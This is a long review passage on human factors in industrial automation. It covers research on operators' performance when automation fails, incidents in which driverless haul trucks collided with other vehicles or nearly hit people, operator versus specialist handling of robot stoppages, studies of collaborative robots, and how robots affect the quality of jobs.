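Few studies have directly measured skill loss among people who run automated equipment, and the work published in 2025 mostly deals with other groups or other outcomes. Shukla and colleagues analysed more than 120 articles, as well as Reddit discussions, in which software designers wrote about AI tools. Many of the designers liked having fewer repetitive tasks, and some feared losing their skills. These fears don't show that skills were lost, and the designers' work differs greatly from running a robot cell.

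Partly automated cars are closer to the subject, because the driver has to be ready to take the wheel. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers' mental workload moved away from a good level, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also recorded many more glances away from the road. These measures of attention during a drive cannot show whether someone drives worse after a year of using partial automation.

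The claim that equipment operators lose their skills is plausible but rests largely on older reasoning. A plant could test it at little cost by timing each operator at manual dispatching every three months and comparing those who practise with those who do not.

### Performance when automation fails

Much more research has looked at what happens within a single experiment when automation stops working. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the lumberjack effect, named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. They argue that as the degree of automation (DOA) rises, meaning that software does more of a task or a later stage of it, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people do worse when the automation fails.

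Their 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments. Few reported the size of their effects, so the analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A score of 1 means that performance consistently improved with more automation, and −1 that it consistently got worse. The average was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a failure. In the six experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, the figures were 0.68 and −0.90.

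The figure of −0.90 is not decisive, because only two of those six experiments measured performance after a failure. Rankings also don't measure how much worse people did, so a plant manager cannot tell from −0.34 whether a takeover would take ten seconds longer or ten minutes longer.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object to applying such results to complex workplaces because only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students. Only one of those four measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect among air traffic controllers.

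They then tested the pattern in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The operators followed test procedures either manually or with help from a computer system at one of three degrees of automation. In some scenarios, a valve failed to close. With more automation, the operators handled this no worse and were more aware of the situation.

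Wickens and colleagues reply that a plant valve failed in the study while the computer system kept working, so the study did not test how operators cope when automation fails. They add that it did not measure routine performance, and that eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. In the awareness test, operators had to identify which readings mattered, and they could do this without knowing the values. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of touch as automation increased.

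*The Harder They Fall?* (2020) answers these criticisms and keeps to the sceptical conclusion. The point about the valve still seems partly right, since an aid that keeps working ought to help. But it weakens the evidence against the pattern without adding any in its favour. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and they regard the question as open. A company that needs an answer for its own plant could switch off the dispatching software during a drill and see how its operators cope.

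### Driverless haul trucks and the people around them

To take over at an open-pit mine, a worker may have to walk up to a stopped truck the size of a house and climb into the cab. Mines protect people from driverless trucks mainly by controlling who is allowed in each area.

An *access zone* is an area that only certain people and vehicles may enter. According to *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* in Australia's Mining Monthly, Fortescue allows only trained people and specially equipped vehicles into these zones. The equipment lets these vehicles work safely around driverless ones, on some systems by projecting a "safety bubble", an area around the vehicle that keeps driverless trucks out. Excavators still have a person in the cab, so driverless trucks regularly have to approach people.

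A *permit* is permission to enter the zone, which a driver may have to request by radio from whoever controls the area. *Road-change procedures* are meant to ensure that the road, the control system's map and what drivers know all change together. Western Australia's code of practice advises mines to separate driverless trucks from staffed vehicles where possible, because removing a hazard works better than rules and protective equipment.

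Access rules can fail even when no automation is involved. The state's mines regulator, then called DMP, investigated an incident in which a light vehicle entered a controlled area without radio contact and became caught on a manned haul truck. The truck pushed it about 40 metres down a wet ramp and stopped only when the light vehicle's occupants reached the driver by radio.

WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night-shift collision between a driverless truck and a water cart. A controller had directed the truck to turn right at a junction and loop round to an excavator. The junction existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a display for following the truck's path but was not fully aware of the turn, and tried to swerve too late. The truck detected the cart but, at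 about 40 kilometres per hour, could not stop in time. The cart's driver suffered minor injuries.

Almost nobody could have completed this takeover. The driver had to notice the turn, understand it and act within moments, because whoever released the new road had left out a step that could have been done hours earlier.

DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) covers a near miss in which driverless trucks restarted after stopping. It began when a trailer providing wireless coverage failed and two trucks stopped. Staff believed that the trucks had lost communications and could not restart. Two operators went to recover them manually. Meanwhile, staff were told to deactivate the vehicles in the area.

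The trucks had kept their connection. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost theirs, and the safety bubble around one of those vehicles was holding them in place. When someone deactivated the last disconnected vehicle, the bubble disappeared. The trucks resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward while the operators were trying to board. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

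Staff correctly noticed that the trucks had stopped but misunderstood why, and every later step followed from that mistake. Deactivating the trucks would have made sense if they had broken down. The indicator lights showed a mode in which nobody should approach, which could have corrected the mistake, but the operators did not look at them. Finally, the trucks returned to autonomous control without anyone deciding that they should.

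A similar incident happened at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, according to Australia's Mining Monthly. After communications were lost, an excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. Communications returned while the operator was on the way back, and a driverless truck reversed into the excavator before the operator could move the boom aside. Nobody was hurt.

The failures in these cases lay in several places:

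| Incident | Machine | Map | Communication | Work rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water cart | Could not stop in time | Junction in the system but not on the ground | Nobody explained the junction's use to drivers | Inadequate control of road changes |
| Boarding the trucks | Did not detect people about to board | No failure identified | Network trailer failed, with little backup | Staff could override critical safety controls |
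| Goonyella | No defect, according to the chief inspector | No failure identified | Network failed, then returned | Inspectorate told mines to review restarts after outages |

The chief inspector found no defect at Goonyella, which means the truck worked as its makers intended. The finding leaves open whether a truck should be able to reverse towards an excavator after an outage before anyone has confirmed where the operator is. A union representative called the collision a failure of safety systems and argued that no vehicle should operate while a worker is on the ground nearby. That rule would have prevented both the Goonyella collision and the near miss with the two trucks, provided the people giving the all-clear knew who was out of their cab.

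Such a collision can also happen at a mine that obeys the law. Australia's Mining Monthly reports that a semi-autonomous dozer shunted an excavator and trapped its driver, whom rescuers freed unhurt. A preliminary assessment in the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* found no material breach of safety law.

Some accidents have little to do with takeovers or access. Fully Loaded reports that two driverless trucks collided at the Jimblebar mine in 2019 after a loss of traction in wet weather. The regulator ordered the mine to put adequate controls in place while it investigated.

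Investigations like these explain how particular accidents happened, but not how often takeovers go wrong, because nobody writes a report when an operator boards a truck safely. Systematic research started only after driverless haul trucks had been in use for years. *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), a doctoral thesis, describes itself as the first study of its kind.

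### Remedies

Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. If a process can fail within seconds, the response must be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and the possible damage is unacceptable, she says the process should not be built.

In both communications failures the haul trucks stopped, and the danger came when they started again. A stopped truck is safe to approach only if it stays stopped until a person releases it, preferably the person about to climb the ladder. DMIRS asks mines to define safe states that people can recognise in the field. It also asks them to consider moving trucks by remote control or having them follow another vehicle, so that nobody has to board them.

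Releasing trucks one at a time reduces production. If an outage stops 50 trucks and a controller spends a minute checking each, the last one waits 50 minutes. Controllers will be under pressure to release them all together, and if the designer allows that, much of the original hazard returns.

Suppliers are also selling systems that intervene by themselves. Arnoldi (2026), in *Tech company Hexagon launches autonomous vehicle intervention system at global scale*, reports on one for surface mines that, according to the company, is meant to prevent collisions. Such a system might help a driver who notices another vehicle too late, but people would have to understand the modes of one more machine.

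Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. At the plant, half an hour of manual dispatching would cover 14 routine loads at a minute each and add about €9 of labour. If the four operators took turns, each would practise every fourth shift instead of once a year.

Spending €9 on this practice seems an easy decision, but the practice doesn't quite match a real failure. An operator who takes over at an agreed time starts with a tidy plant and knows where everything is, while after a real failure the hard part is finding out where everything is. The plant should therefore also hold some drills without warning, at times when a few late loads would do little harm.

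Bainbridge considers simulators essential where hands-on practice is impossible. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wants operators to practise general strategies for extreme situations rather than specific responses. She finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

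Training also fails if the supplier withholds what people need to know. Hollnagel and Dekker's *The ironies of human factors* discusses the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The manufacturer insisted that pilots who had flown earlier models needed no further training, and did not tell them about software that could push the nose down. Mine staff who do not know the difference between a waiting truck and a suspended one are in a similar position, though it would be much easier to teach them what they need to know.

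**Earlier and better warnings.** Alarms help people notice faults, but a large number of flashing lights confuses them. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If a vehicle at the plant has a worn wheel and gets slower every week, the software gives its loads to the other nine, and deliveries stay on time until a second vehicle breaks down. Bainbridge recommends making the automation report unusual corrections as well as bad results. Here, an alarm would go off when one vehicle's share of the loads dropped.

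A warning may also come too late or go unnoticed. The trucks that nearly hit the two operators sounded their horns as required, giving them just enough time to escape. NASA training slides state that transparent automation can reduce the problems caused by failures because it helps people follow the situation. This is plausible, but a display may not be enough, since the driver of the water cart had one for this purpose.

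**Intermediate automation.** If people suffer most when software chooses the action, a designer could leave that choice to them. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) supports this with an experiment on a simulated combat flight, in which the computer found and identified targets and the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots responded faster to a separate monitoring task when the work was split this way than when the computer did everything.

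No level of automation removes this drawback, however. The 2014 meta-analysis found no clear optimum, and in a study that Bainbridge cites, computer help made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. At the plant, approving a transport plan every half hour keeps operators involved only if they sometimes change the plan. Operators who approve 500 plans in a row without reading them will be as unprepared to take over as if they had never been asked to approve any.

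For heavy machines, a safe stop that lasts until someone ends it is probably the best place to start, because it does not depend on a tired person reacting well. Practice in taking over matters more where stopping is expensive or impossible, or where the takeover lasts for hours.

### When improvisation keeps the system working

Most of these remedies treat people as the weak part of the system. Hollnagel and Dekker object that the variability in human performance that engineers try to reduce also makes the engineers' solutions work. Designers plan for work as they imagine it, but actual work always differs, and people adapt to make up the difference.

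In one of their examples, a hospital introduced new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery, but its standard displays did not let the staff follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before each operation, technicians therefore went through an elaborate routine of plugging in cables, labelling channels and calling up a particular window. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although nobody had designed it. Enforcing the standard set-up would have made the operations more dangerous.

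The near miss with the two trucks supports this argument and also shows its limits. An operator climbed into a truck that had started to move and brought it under control, although no boarding procedure includes this step. But staff had also improvised earlier, when they deactivated the vehicles around the trucks, and DMIRS lists their ability to override critical safety controls among the causes of the near miss.

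Hollnagel and Dekker want organisations to keep variability in work within acceptable limits by finding out how people really do it, but they give no rule for setting those limits. For the mine, a sensible limit would be to let staff adapt almost any part of a recovery except the controls that hold a truck still while someone is near it.

One suggested way to find out how people work is to ask them, among other things, "What is the stupidest thing we're asking you to do?" There had been time to ask the operators at the mine. DMIRS notes that the communications had failed before and that the operators may have grown used to the failures.

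## Who deals with stoppages: operators or specialists

When a robot cell at the frame-welding plant stops, either the operator beside it or a specialist from elsewhere gets it running again. The choice affects both how long the cell stands still and how often it stops.

Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990) call these arrangements *specialist control* and *operator control* in *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance*. Under specialist control, operators run and watch the machine and call an engineer or technician when there is a problem. Under operator control, they deal with most problems themselves and leave the rest to specialists. Specialist control was more common in 1990.

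### One stoppage, two ways

Suppose welding wire jams in a robot's torch at 10.15. Under specialist control, the operator calls the technician, who is freeing a vehicle at the other end of the hall and arrives at 10.25. The technician clears the jam, makes a test weld, restarts the robot at 10.30 and writes "wire feed" in the log. The operator fitted a new reel shortly before the jam and noticed a kink in the wire, but the technician doesn't ask about it.

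Under operator control, the operator clears the jam, makes the test weld and restarts the robot at 10.20. The cell loses five minutes instead of 15. The technician knows more about welding robots, but only the operator saw what happened before the stop, and so suspects the kink and checks the next reel before fitting it.

### Calculating downtime

Downtime is the number of stoppages multiplied by their average length. The length consists of waiting for someone who can do the repair, and the repair itself:

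downtime = number of stoppages × (waiting time + repair time).

A crew at the plant works five shifts a week, during which the two robot cells stop 20 times. Suppose, with invented figures, that eight of these stops are for changing reels and cleaning, which operators do under either arrangement. The other 12 are faults, each requiring ten minutes of waiting and five minutes of repair. Eight of the faults are jammed wire or a frame sitting crooked in its clamp, which an operator could fix. The other four are failed drives or safety sensors, which need the technician.

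| | Faults per week | Operators fix | Average length | Downtime per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist control | 12 | 0 | 15 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Operator control, at first | 12 | 8 | 8.3 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Operator control, with prevention | 9 | 6 | 8.3 minutes | 75 minutes |

The operators' eight repairs take 40 minutes and the technician's four calls take 60, for a total of 100 minutes. If the crew then learns to prevent a quarter of each kind of fault, six repairs and three calls remain, and the total falls to 75 minutes.

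Faster repairs reduce the average length of a stop, and prevention reduces the number of stops. A plant that records only total downtime cannot tell which of the two reduced it. Prevention saves more time when stops are longer. Cutting the faults from 12 to nine would save 45 minutes under specialist control, compared with 25 minutes once operators do the simple repairs.

The figures are for operators who know which faults they can fix. If operators instead spend five minutes on each of the 12 stoppages and fail to fix four, those four last 20 minutes each and the weekly total is 120 minutes, still well below 180. With these times, having the operator try first shortens stoppages on average if the chance of success is better than one in three, provided a failed attempt does no damage.

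### The evidence from field studies

Wall and colleagues redesigned jobs on computer-controlled assembly machines, moving control from specialists to operators, and followed the results over time. The change reduced downtime, especially on "high-variance" systems, which have more disturbances. Operators also reported more satisfaction with the work itself and less pressure.

The drop in pressure is a little surprising, because operators who handle faults take on mental demands and responsibility as well as authority. The theoretical framework in *Advanced manufacturing technology and work design*, by Wall, Corbett and colleagues, treats control, cognitive demand and production responsibility as separate features of a job. An operator who is allowed to repair a robot has more control over it, but also has to diagnose faults and can do expensive damage.

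Following the same workplace through a change avoids one weakness of comparing two factories, which may differ in their products, machines and managers. But people may work better simply because someone is studying them. Toby Wall, Stephen Wood and Desmond Leach recall the best-known example in their chapter of *International Review of Industrial and Organizational Psychology*, edited by Cooper and Robertson (2004). In the Hawthorne studies of the 1920s and 1930s, performance rose when the investigators improved working conditions and also when they made them worse again.

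That effect alone would not obviously help the high-variance machines more, so the larger gain there supports operator control. However, some of the difference may arise simply because machines that stop often have more downtime to cut.

The 1990 result did not show how operators achieve the reduction. Jackson and Wall argued in 1991 that people who can make decisions themselves respond to operating problems faster or more effectively. A faster response mainly reduces waiting time. If operators also learn to prevent faults, they avoid repairs too, and the benefit should grow with experience.

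In *Operator work design and robotics system performance*, Wall, Jackson and Davids (1992) used data from a robot line for 101 shifts before a new payment system was introduced and 127 shifts after. The new system led operators to take more responsibility for dealing with faults, and the share of time the line was running then rose progressively. At first the gain came from less downtime per incident, which Wall and colleagues attribute to a quicker response. Later gains came from preventing faults.

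The plant's table shows the same order, which makes sense if operators learn from the faults they handle. An operator with permission to clear a jam can save the ten-minute wait on the first day, but will take longer to find out that kinked reels cause jams. A two-week study might therefore have shown the quicker response but not the prevention.

Wall and colleagues call the study "serendipitous", and the researchers did not have to persuade anyone to take over faults, so their attention is less likely to have caused the improvement. The main weakness is the new payment system, which could have affected output in several ways. If it rewarded production, for example, operators may have tried harder at everything, including work unrelated to faults. The delay before prevention began to help is evidence against a simple burst of effort, but better pay for output could also have given operators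 a reason to study the causes of stoppages.

The study is therefore good evidence that operators who take over faults can shorten stops and then make them less frequent, but weaker evidence that they would do so if management changed only their permissions. The miners at the composite coal face, too, shared both the tasks and the pay. If the plant gave operators access to the fault menus but still rewarded them only for the number of loads they dispatch, they might reasonably leave the robots to the technician.

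### Why uncertainty matters

Operator control should help most where *process uncertainty* is high, meaning that disturbances are frequent and hard to predict. The sociotechnical reason, which Parker and Grote (2020) give in *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond*, is that people with authority can deal with a disturbance at its source instead of referring it up the hierarchy.

When faults are frequent, short waits add up and operators get regular practice. Variety matters because it makes the faults hard for an engineer to eliminate with a single fix. If all 12 weekly faults at the plant were jams caused by the same worn part, the best response would be to replace the part, and the plant would not need to reorganise anyone's job.

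Operator control works poorly when faults are rare but varied. Suppose the plant had one fault a week, and a different one each time. Its four operators would seldom see the same fault twice, while a technician who also looked after nine other plants would see ten faults a week. The technician would learn faster, and the plant would lose only ten minutes a week waiting for the technician.

The operator's presence is most valuable when faults are both frequent and varied, because no single repair removes the problem, each call to a specialist takes time, and the clues are often in what happened just before the stop. The 1990 result for high-variance machines fits this explanation, although it does not separate the effect of frequency from that of variety.

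The same reasoning counts against giving operators more authority everywhere. Wall, Cordery and Clegg (2002), in *Empowerment, Performance, and Operational Uncertainty*, dispute the belief, popular at the time, that empowerment always improves performance. In a survey of 564 British manufacturers described in the 2004 chapter, 72% had adopted some form of empowerment and 23% used it extensively. Four years later, the share of extensive users had nearly doubled. However, "empowerment" covers many practices, and a company can consult its workers about the canteen without giving them access to the fault menus.

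### Collaborative robots in 15 Dutch companies

The machines in the field studies are more than 30 years old. Many smaller manufacturers now buy *collaborative robots*, or cobots, which are robot arms intended to be easy to program and safe to use near people, often without a cage. They seem well suited to operator control. *Zooming in on the Impact of Collaborative Robot Arms in Manufacturing Workplaces* (Wolffgramm, Corporaal and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 36 managers and operators at 15 small and medium-sized Dutch companies about how they use cobots. Six of the companies used them for welding and four for loading machines. The others used them for tasks such as packing and inspection.

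Operators had a good deal of control. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed said they programmed the cobot, and the job usually included troubleshooting. Of the 17 who described how their work had changed, 14 reported more problem-solving, because the cobot caused more technical trouble than manual work had. Some of those who reported no change in problem-solving were not allowed to solve the problems themselves.

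Yet the cobots often stood still, and in five companies the operator noticed too late that the machine had stopped. Operators typically watched the first few products, decided that the program worked and went off to do something else, sometimes in another part of the factory. In nine of the 15 companies, operators became less aware of what the cobot was doing. One operator measured one product at 11.00, a second at 15.00 and a third at 16.30 before going home, and fully trusted the machine if all three were right.

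The downtime formula therefore needs a third part, the time before anyone notices the fault. If the plant's operators are busy elsewhere and notice each fault ten minutes late, the eight stoppages they fix last 15 minutes each and the four the technician fixes last 25, for a total of 220 minutes a week. This is more than the 180 minutes under specialist control, where the operator stood next to the cell and called at once. A signal to the operator's phone would remove most of the delay, provided the operator can leave the other job.

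Some stoppages cause no loss. The companies valued cobots partly because they freed operators for other work, and a stopped cobot delays nothing if the next machine already has enough parts. Some companies also ran cobots in the evening or at night to make up for their slow pace. If a cobot jams after the last person has gone home, it can stay stopped until morning, regardless of who is allowed to clear the jam.

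Although the cobots were adaptable, those in six companies handled only one to three types of product. Reprogramming took a long time, and new products could need new moulds or fixtures, so managers kept to large batches and repeat orders. A narrow range of products probably means fewer kinds of disturbance, which would reduce the benefit of operator control. But if operators learned to reprogram quickly, a company could make a wider range of products, and the operators' knowledge would then be more useful.

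Wolffgramm and colleagues had no measurements of uptime or downtime and did not compare operator control with specialist control. They chose companies that were available and relied on people's memories of work before the cobot. The interviews reveal a problem that gets little attention in the older studies, but not how many minutes companies lose to it.

### An experiment with different amounts of control

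A second study, *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies* (Wolffgramm, Corporaal and Groen, 2025), varied the operators' control directly. Forty students assembled five computer keyboards by hand and then five more with a cobot. They had seven and a half minutes to put 40 keys in the right places on each keyboard. The cobot could fetch the keyboard, scan its barcode, collect the keys and inspect the result.

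A card game assigned the students to one of three groups. The first could only pause the cobot. The second could also change its speed and take tasks back from it. The third could do all of this and rewrite its programs. The researchers planted a fault in one program, which made the cobot collect three wrong keys.

| | Pause only | Also speed and tasks | Also programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 15 | 13 | 12 |
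| Keyboards finished faster than by hand | 21% | 44% | 36% |
| Change in keyboards that were on time and free of errors | +7% | 0% | −9% |
| Students who handled the planted fault correctly most of the time | 6 of 15 | 4 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Requests for help | 12 | 8 | 22 |

Letting students change the speed and the division of tasks helped more of them work faster than by hand. Letting them also rewrite programs did not increase that number, and fewer keyboards met the standard, mainly because students missed the deadline. Half of the third group changed at least one program. Two students who did so without help introduced faults that left keys missing or made the cobot halt in unexpected places.

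The third group did best on the planted fault, partly because some of its members deleted the faulty step from the program. Wolffgramm and colleagues use the planted fault to measure whether people trust the cobot too much, and the deletion makes their measure harder to interpret. But it may be the most interesting result for the question of stoppages, because these students prevented the fault from recurring by removing its cause, which members of the other groups could not do.

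The experiment's conditions were unfavourable to operator control. A session with the cobot lasted at most 45 minutes, so students had to learn to program and then had almost no time to benefit from it. Six said they did not change the programs because of the deadline. On the robot line in 1992, operators had 127 shifts, and prevention of stoppages still came after the first gains.

The study cannot show whether the older findings still hold, because the researchers did not measure downtime, the groups were small and the participants were beginners. Together with the interviews, it suggests that two conditions need more attention than they used to get. Operators have to notice that the machine has stopped, and they need time away from production targets to find out why. Where a plant meets both conditions, there is no obvious reason to expect a cobot to reverse the 1990 result.

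### Safety, locks and outside suppliers

Some repairs should stay with specialists even if operators could learn them. For example, changing a safety sensor's settings can invalidate the cell's safety assessment. Operators can clear jams or correct the position of a weld, as long as the safety functions are unchanged. Operators who clear jams have to reach into the cell more often, so they need training in how to make sure the robot stays stopped.

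A supplier can support this distinction with two levels of access, but the plant's service contract puts everything behind a single password. Suppose the robot will not restart until someone acknowledges the fault in the password-protected menu. An operator could then straighten a crooked frame in a minute and still wait ten minutes for the technician to press a button. The week's downtime would stay close to 180 minutes, however skilled the operators became.

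Plants that rely on outside maintenance lose more production time waiting for repairs. Machine Design's *Industrial Robots* (2023) describes a robot failure that halts a whole line when the integrator, the company that installs and services the robots, cannot come until the next morning. If six working hours pass before the engineer arrives at the frame-welding plant, the failure causes 360 minutes of downtime, as much as two ordinary weeks of faults under specialist control.

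The article promotes a system that lets integrators correct errors remotely, reducing service calls from hours or days to minutes. Fast remote help would be a serious alternative to operator control. If a remote engineer responded to each fault within three minutes and could repair it in another five, the plant would lose 96 minutes a week to its 12 faults. That is slightly less than the 100 minutes it loses when operators handle faults but have not yet learned to prevent them. A supplier with access to hundreds of similar robots might also spot a design fault that no single plant would recognise.

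But a remote engineer cannot straighten a frame or see a kinked reel outside the camera's view. Quality Magazine, in another article that promotes remote control, warns that a remote instruction could override safety settings on site. The engineer may not know that an operator has just reached into the cell. Remote help seems a good addition for software faults, provided that someone beside the robot has to confirm that the cell is clear before the robot moves. It helps much less with the eight simple faults at the plant, which someone has to fix by hand.

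### What training costs

In the keyboard experiment, the group that could rewrite programs made 22 requests for help. Wolffgramm and colleagues judge this arrangement the most flexible but the least affordable. They needed six months to build and test the workstations, which were still less robust than they wanted. They advise beginning with ready-made program modules that operators can combine, and letting them edit individual commands later. An engineer or a helpdesk should be available when operators get stuck.

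Whether the training is worth the expense depends largely on the number of faults. Suppose that each of the plant's four operators needs two days of training, at €40 an hour, and that an hour of downtime in one cell costs €100. The training then costs €2,560. If faster repairs save 80 minutes of downtime a week, it pays for itself in about 19 weeks. If operators also prevent faults, the saving rises to 105 minutes a week, and the training pays for itself in about 15 weeks. If the plant had only one simple fault a week, operators would save ten minutes of waiting, and the training would take almost three years to pay for itself.

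## Effects on the content, pace and safety of jobs

In the 1990 field study of assembly machines, operators who took over handling faults reported less pressure, even though they had harder problems to solve. Robert Karasek's demand-control model may explain this. In 1979, Karasek argued that mental strain depends on the combination of a job's demands and the worker's control over how to meet them.

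### Demands and control

*Demands* in this model are mainly psychological, such as a fast pace or conflicting instructions. *Control*, which Karasek called decision latitude, combines the authority to make decisions with the chance to use skills. If each can be high or low, there are four types of job:

| Type of job | Demands | Control | Possible example at the frame-welding plant |
|---|---|---|---|
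| High-strain | High | Low | Loading frames at the pace of a robot cell |
| Active | High | High | Running a cell, repairing it and adjusting its program |
| Passive | Low | Low | Watching the vehicle display with the fault menus locked |
| Low-strain | Low | High | Servicing machines to a schedule the technician sets |

Karasek expected the most strain in jobs with high demands and low control ("high-strain" jobs) and the most learning in jobs with high demands and high control ("active" jobs). When welding wire jams, an operator who has to wait for the technician still has the same production target but no means of meeting it. Authority to clear such faults gives the operator problems to solve and moves the job from high-strain towards active, which could make it both harder and less stressful.

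A designer who follows the leftover rule when automating work tends to create passive jobs, while a manager who speeds up a robot cell without giving its operator more authority creates a high-strain job.

Karasek's demand-control model does not fit supervisory work perfectly. Parker and Grote point out that sustained vigilance is highly fatiguing, even when the job seems to involve few demands, as in watching a quiet screen. Researchers also disagree about whether control protects people from the effects of high demands or benefits them about equally whatever the demands. Because the demands in the model are mostly mental, it is of limited use for predicting which workers will develop physical problems such as shoulder pain.

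### Five features of a job

Parker and Grote sort the aspects of a job that technology can change into five groups. Job autonomy, skill use, feedback and social relations are *resources*, which help people reach their goals, cope or learn. The fifth group is physical and mental demands.

*Robots, meaning, and self-determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2024) summarises Barrett and colleagues' study of a hospital pharmacy that bought a robot to dispense drugs. Assistants used to select medicines from the shelves and bring them to the pharmacists. Once the robot did this, the assistants mostly loaded it.

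Machines can increase workers' *autonomy* by giving them information where they work. If the operators at the frame-welding plant can see that a cell will run out of parts in 12 minutes, they can send a vehicle without asking the shift leader. The pharmacy assistants, however, lost autonomy because the robot now determined where they put each item.

The assistants also lost some *skill use*, since nobody needed their knowledge of the shelves any more. Parker and Grote describe a better outcome with a surgical robot, which the surgeon operates from a console away from the patient. At first the scrub nurses did little except prepare the instruments and clean up. Then a frustrated trainee surgeon who wanted time at the console asked a senior nurse to take over at the patient's side. The nurse became very good at it, and without anyone planning it, the nurses ended up with a bigger role than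 before the robot arrived, manipulating instruments inside the patient's body.

For *feedback*, Parker and Grote use Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 distinction between *automating*, which means using machines mainly to replace effort and skill, and *informating*, which means using the data from those machines to help workers make complex decisions. A welding robot that shows its operator the current and wire speed for every seam helps the operator trace a bad weld to a particular reel. Another study of surgical robots found the opposite effect on learning. Senior surgeons did more of each operation themselves, and trainees got less practice. When trainees did take the console, the screen magnified their movements up to ten times, and they often faced more intense criticism. They finished their training authorised to perform robotic surgery, although they lacked the skill to do it.

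The effects on social relations in the pharmacy depended on people's jobs. Pharmacists received medicines faster and had more time to advise patients. After the pharmacy changed its layout for the robot, the assistants' work became less visible, or visible in the wrong way, and this reinforced their low status.

Machines can reduce physical demands by taking over heavy lifting, but they can add mental demands by recording everything a person does. Parker and Grote relay a recommendation to use such monitoring only for learning and development, not as a deterrent. For example, a log of every missed pick could be used to help a new worker improve or to justify a warning letter.

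None of these effects depends on the machine alone. In a 1986 study, introducing CT scanners gave technologists more influence in one hospital, while radiologists stayed central in another. But Parker and Grote chose their cases to illustrate both gains and losses, so the cases cannot show which are more common.

### The dispute over skill

Sociologists have argued for half a century about how automation usually affects jobs. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, argued that companies use machines to separate planning from doing. One of his examples was the numerically controlled machine tool. A machinist used to read the drawing, choose the cutting speeds and make the part. With numerical control, a programmer in an office could make these decisions, and a lower-paid worker could load the metal. Managers also gained power, because workers who know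 only a fragment of the job find it harder to resist them.

This argument is known as the deskilling thesis. Its weak point is the assumption that managers get what they want. Programs contain errors and metal varies, so a company that removes all skill from the shop floor may have nobody there who can keep the machines running.

The German sociologists Horst Kern and Michael Schumann described a different trend in *Das Ende der Arbeitsteilung?* ("The end of the division of labour?", 1984). In the car, machine-tool and chemical industries, they found companies giving skilled production workers broader jobs that combined running the equipment with monitoring and maintaining it. The companies did this because they lost a lot of money when expensive machines stood still. In their account, the gains went mainly to qualified workers in these core industries, while other workers were left behind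 or lost their jobs.

One view is that outcomes for workers depend on how qualified they already are. Parker and Grote cite economists who argue that skilled workers do tasks that are hard to replace, so they can bargain for better work as well as better pay.

The three positions are easier to reconcile than they look. In an example with invented figures, the frame-welding plant might once have employed six welders with two years of training each, and now employ four robot loaders with two weeks of training each and one programmer with three years. Braverman could cite the loaders as evidence, and Kern and Schumann could cite the programmer. If the plant taught the loaders to program, the balance of skills would change even though the robots stayed the same.

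The pharmacy case suggests that qualification is only part of the explanation. Before the robot arrived, the technicians and assistants did much the same work. The robot often stalled, and only the technicians were allowed to fix it, even though the assistants knew how. Formal qualifications may have determined who was allowed to do this. The technicians gained a sense of competence and status.

### Robots and meaningful work

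To look for an average effect across many workplaces, Nikolova and colleagues combined answers from the European Working Conditions Survey for 2010, 2015 and 2021 with counts of industrial robots in 14 industries and 20 countries. For each industry, they calculated the change in the number of robots per 10,000 workers over the previous few years. Doubling this measure means adding robots twice as fast, rather than having twice as many.

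Doubling robot use reduced workers' sense of doing useful, fulfilling work by 0.9% and their autonomy (choice over the order, methods and speed of tasks) by 1%. Workers also felt less competent and less supported by colleagues, but these results were less robust.

An industry in trouble might buy robots and also make its jobs worse, which would produce a misleading correlation between robots and job quality. Nikolova and colleagues therefore used an *instrumental variable*, something that affects the number of robots but should not affect job quality in any other way. They predicted robot adoption in each country's industries from adoption in the same industries abroad. For example, a dispute between Dutch carmakers and their staff should not influence how many robots Spanish carmakers buy. The method cannot rule out a cause that affects an industry in every country, such as a worldwide slump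 in car sales.

To show that the effects matter, they calculate what would happen if the food industry raised its robot level to that of the car industry, a 7.5-fold increase. They multiply 0.9% by 7.5 to get a 6.8% fall in meaningfulness. This seems too high, because their model uses a scale close to a logarithm, on which each doubling has about the same effect. Going from 74 robots per 10,000 workers to 629 is roughly three doublings, which would reduce meaningfulness by about 2.8%. The calculation also switches from growth in the number of robots to the number itself.

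Autonomy fell more among people with repetitive tasks, but did not fall among people who worked with computers. Nikolova and colleagues interpret working with a computer as being in control of the machine, although someone who spends the day on email could also report working with one. The loss of autonomy was smaller among people with higher education, which fits the idea of a split by qualification. But the loss of meaning was similar regardless of people's tasks, skills or age.

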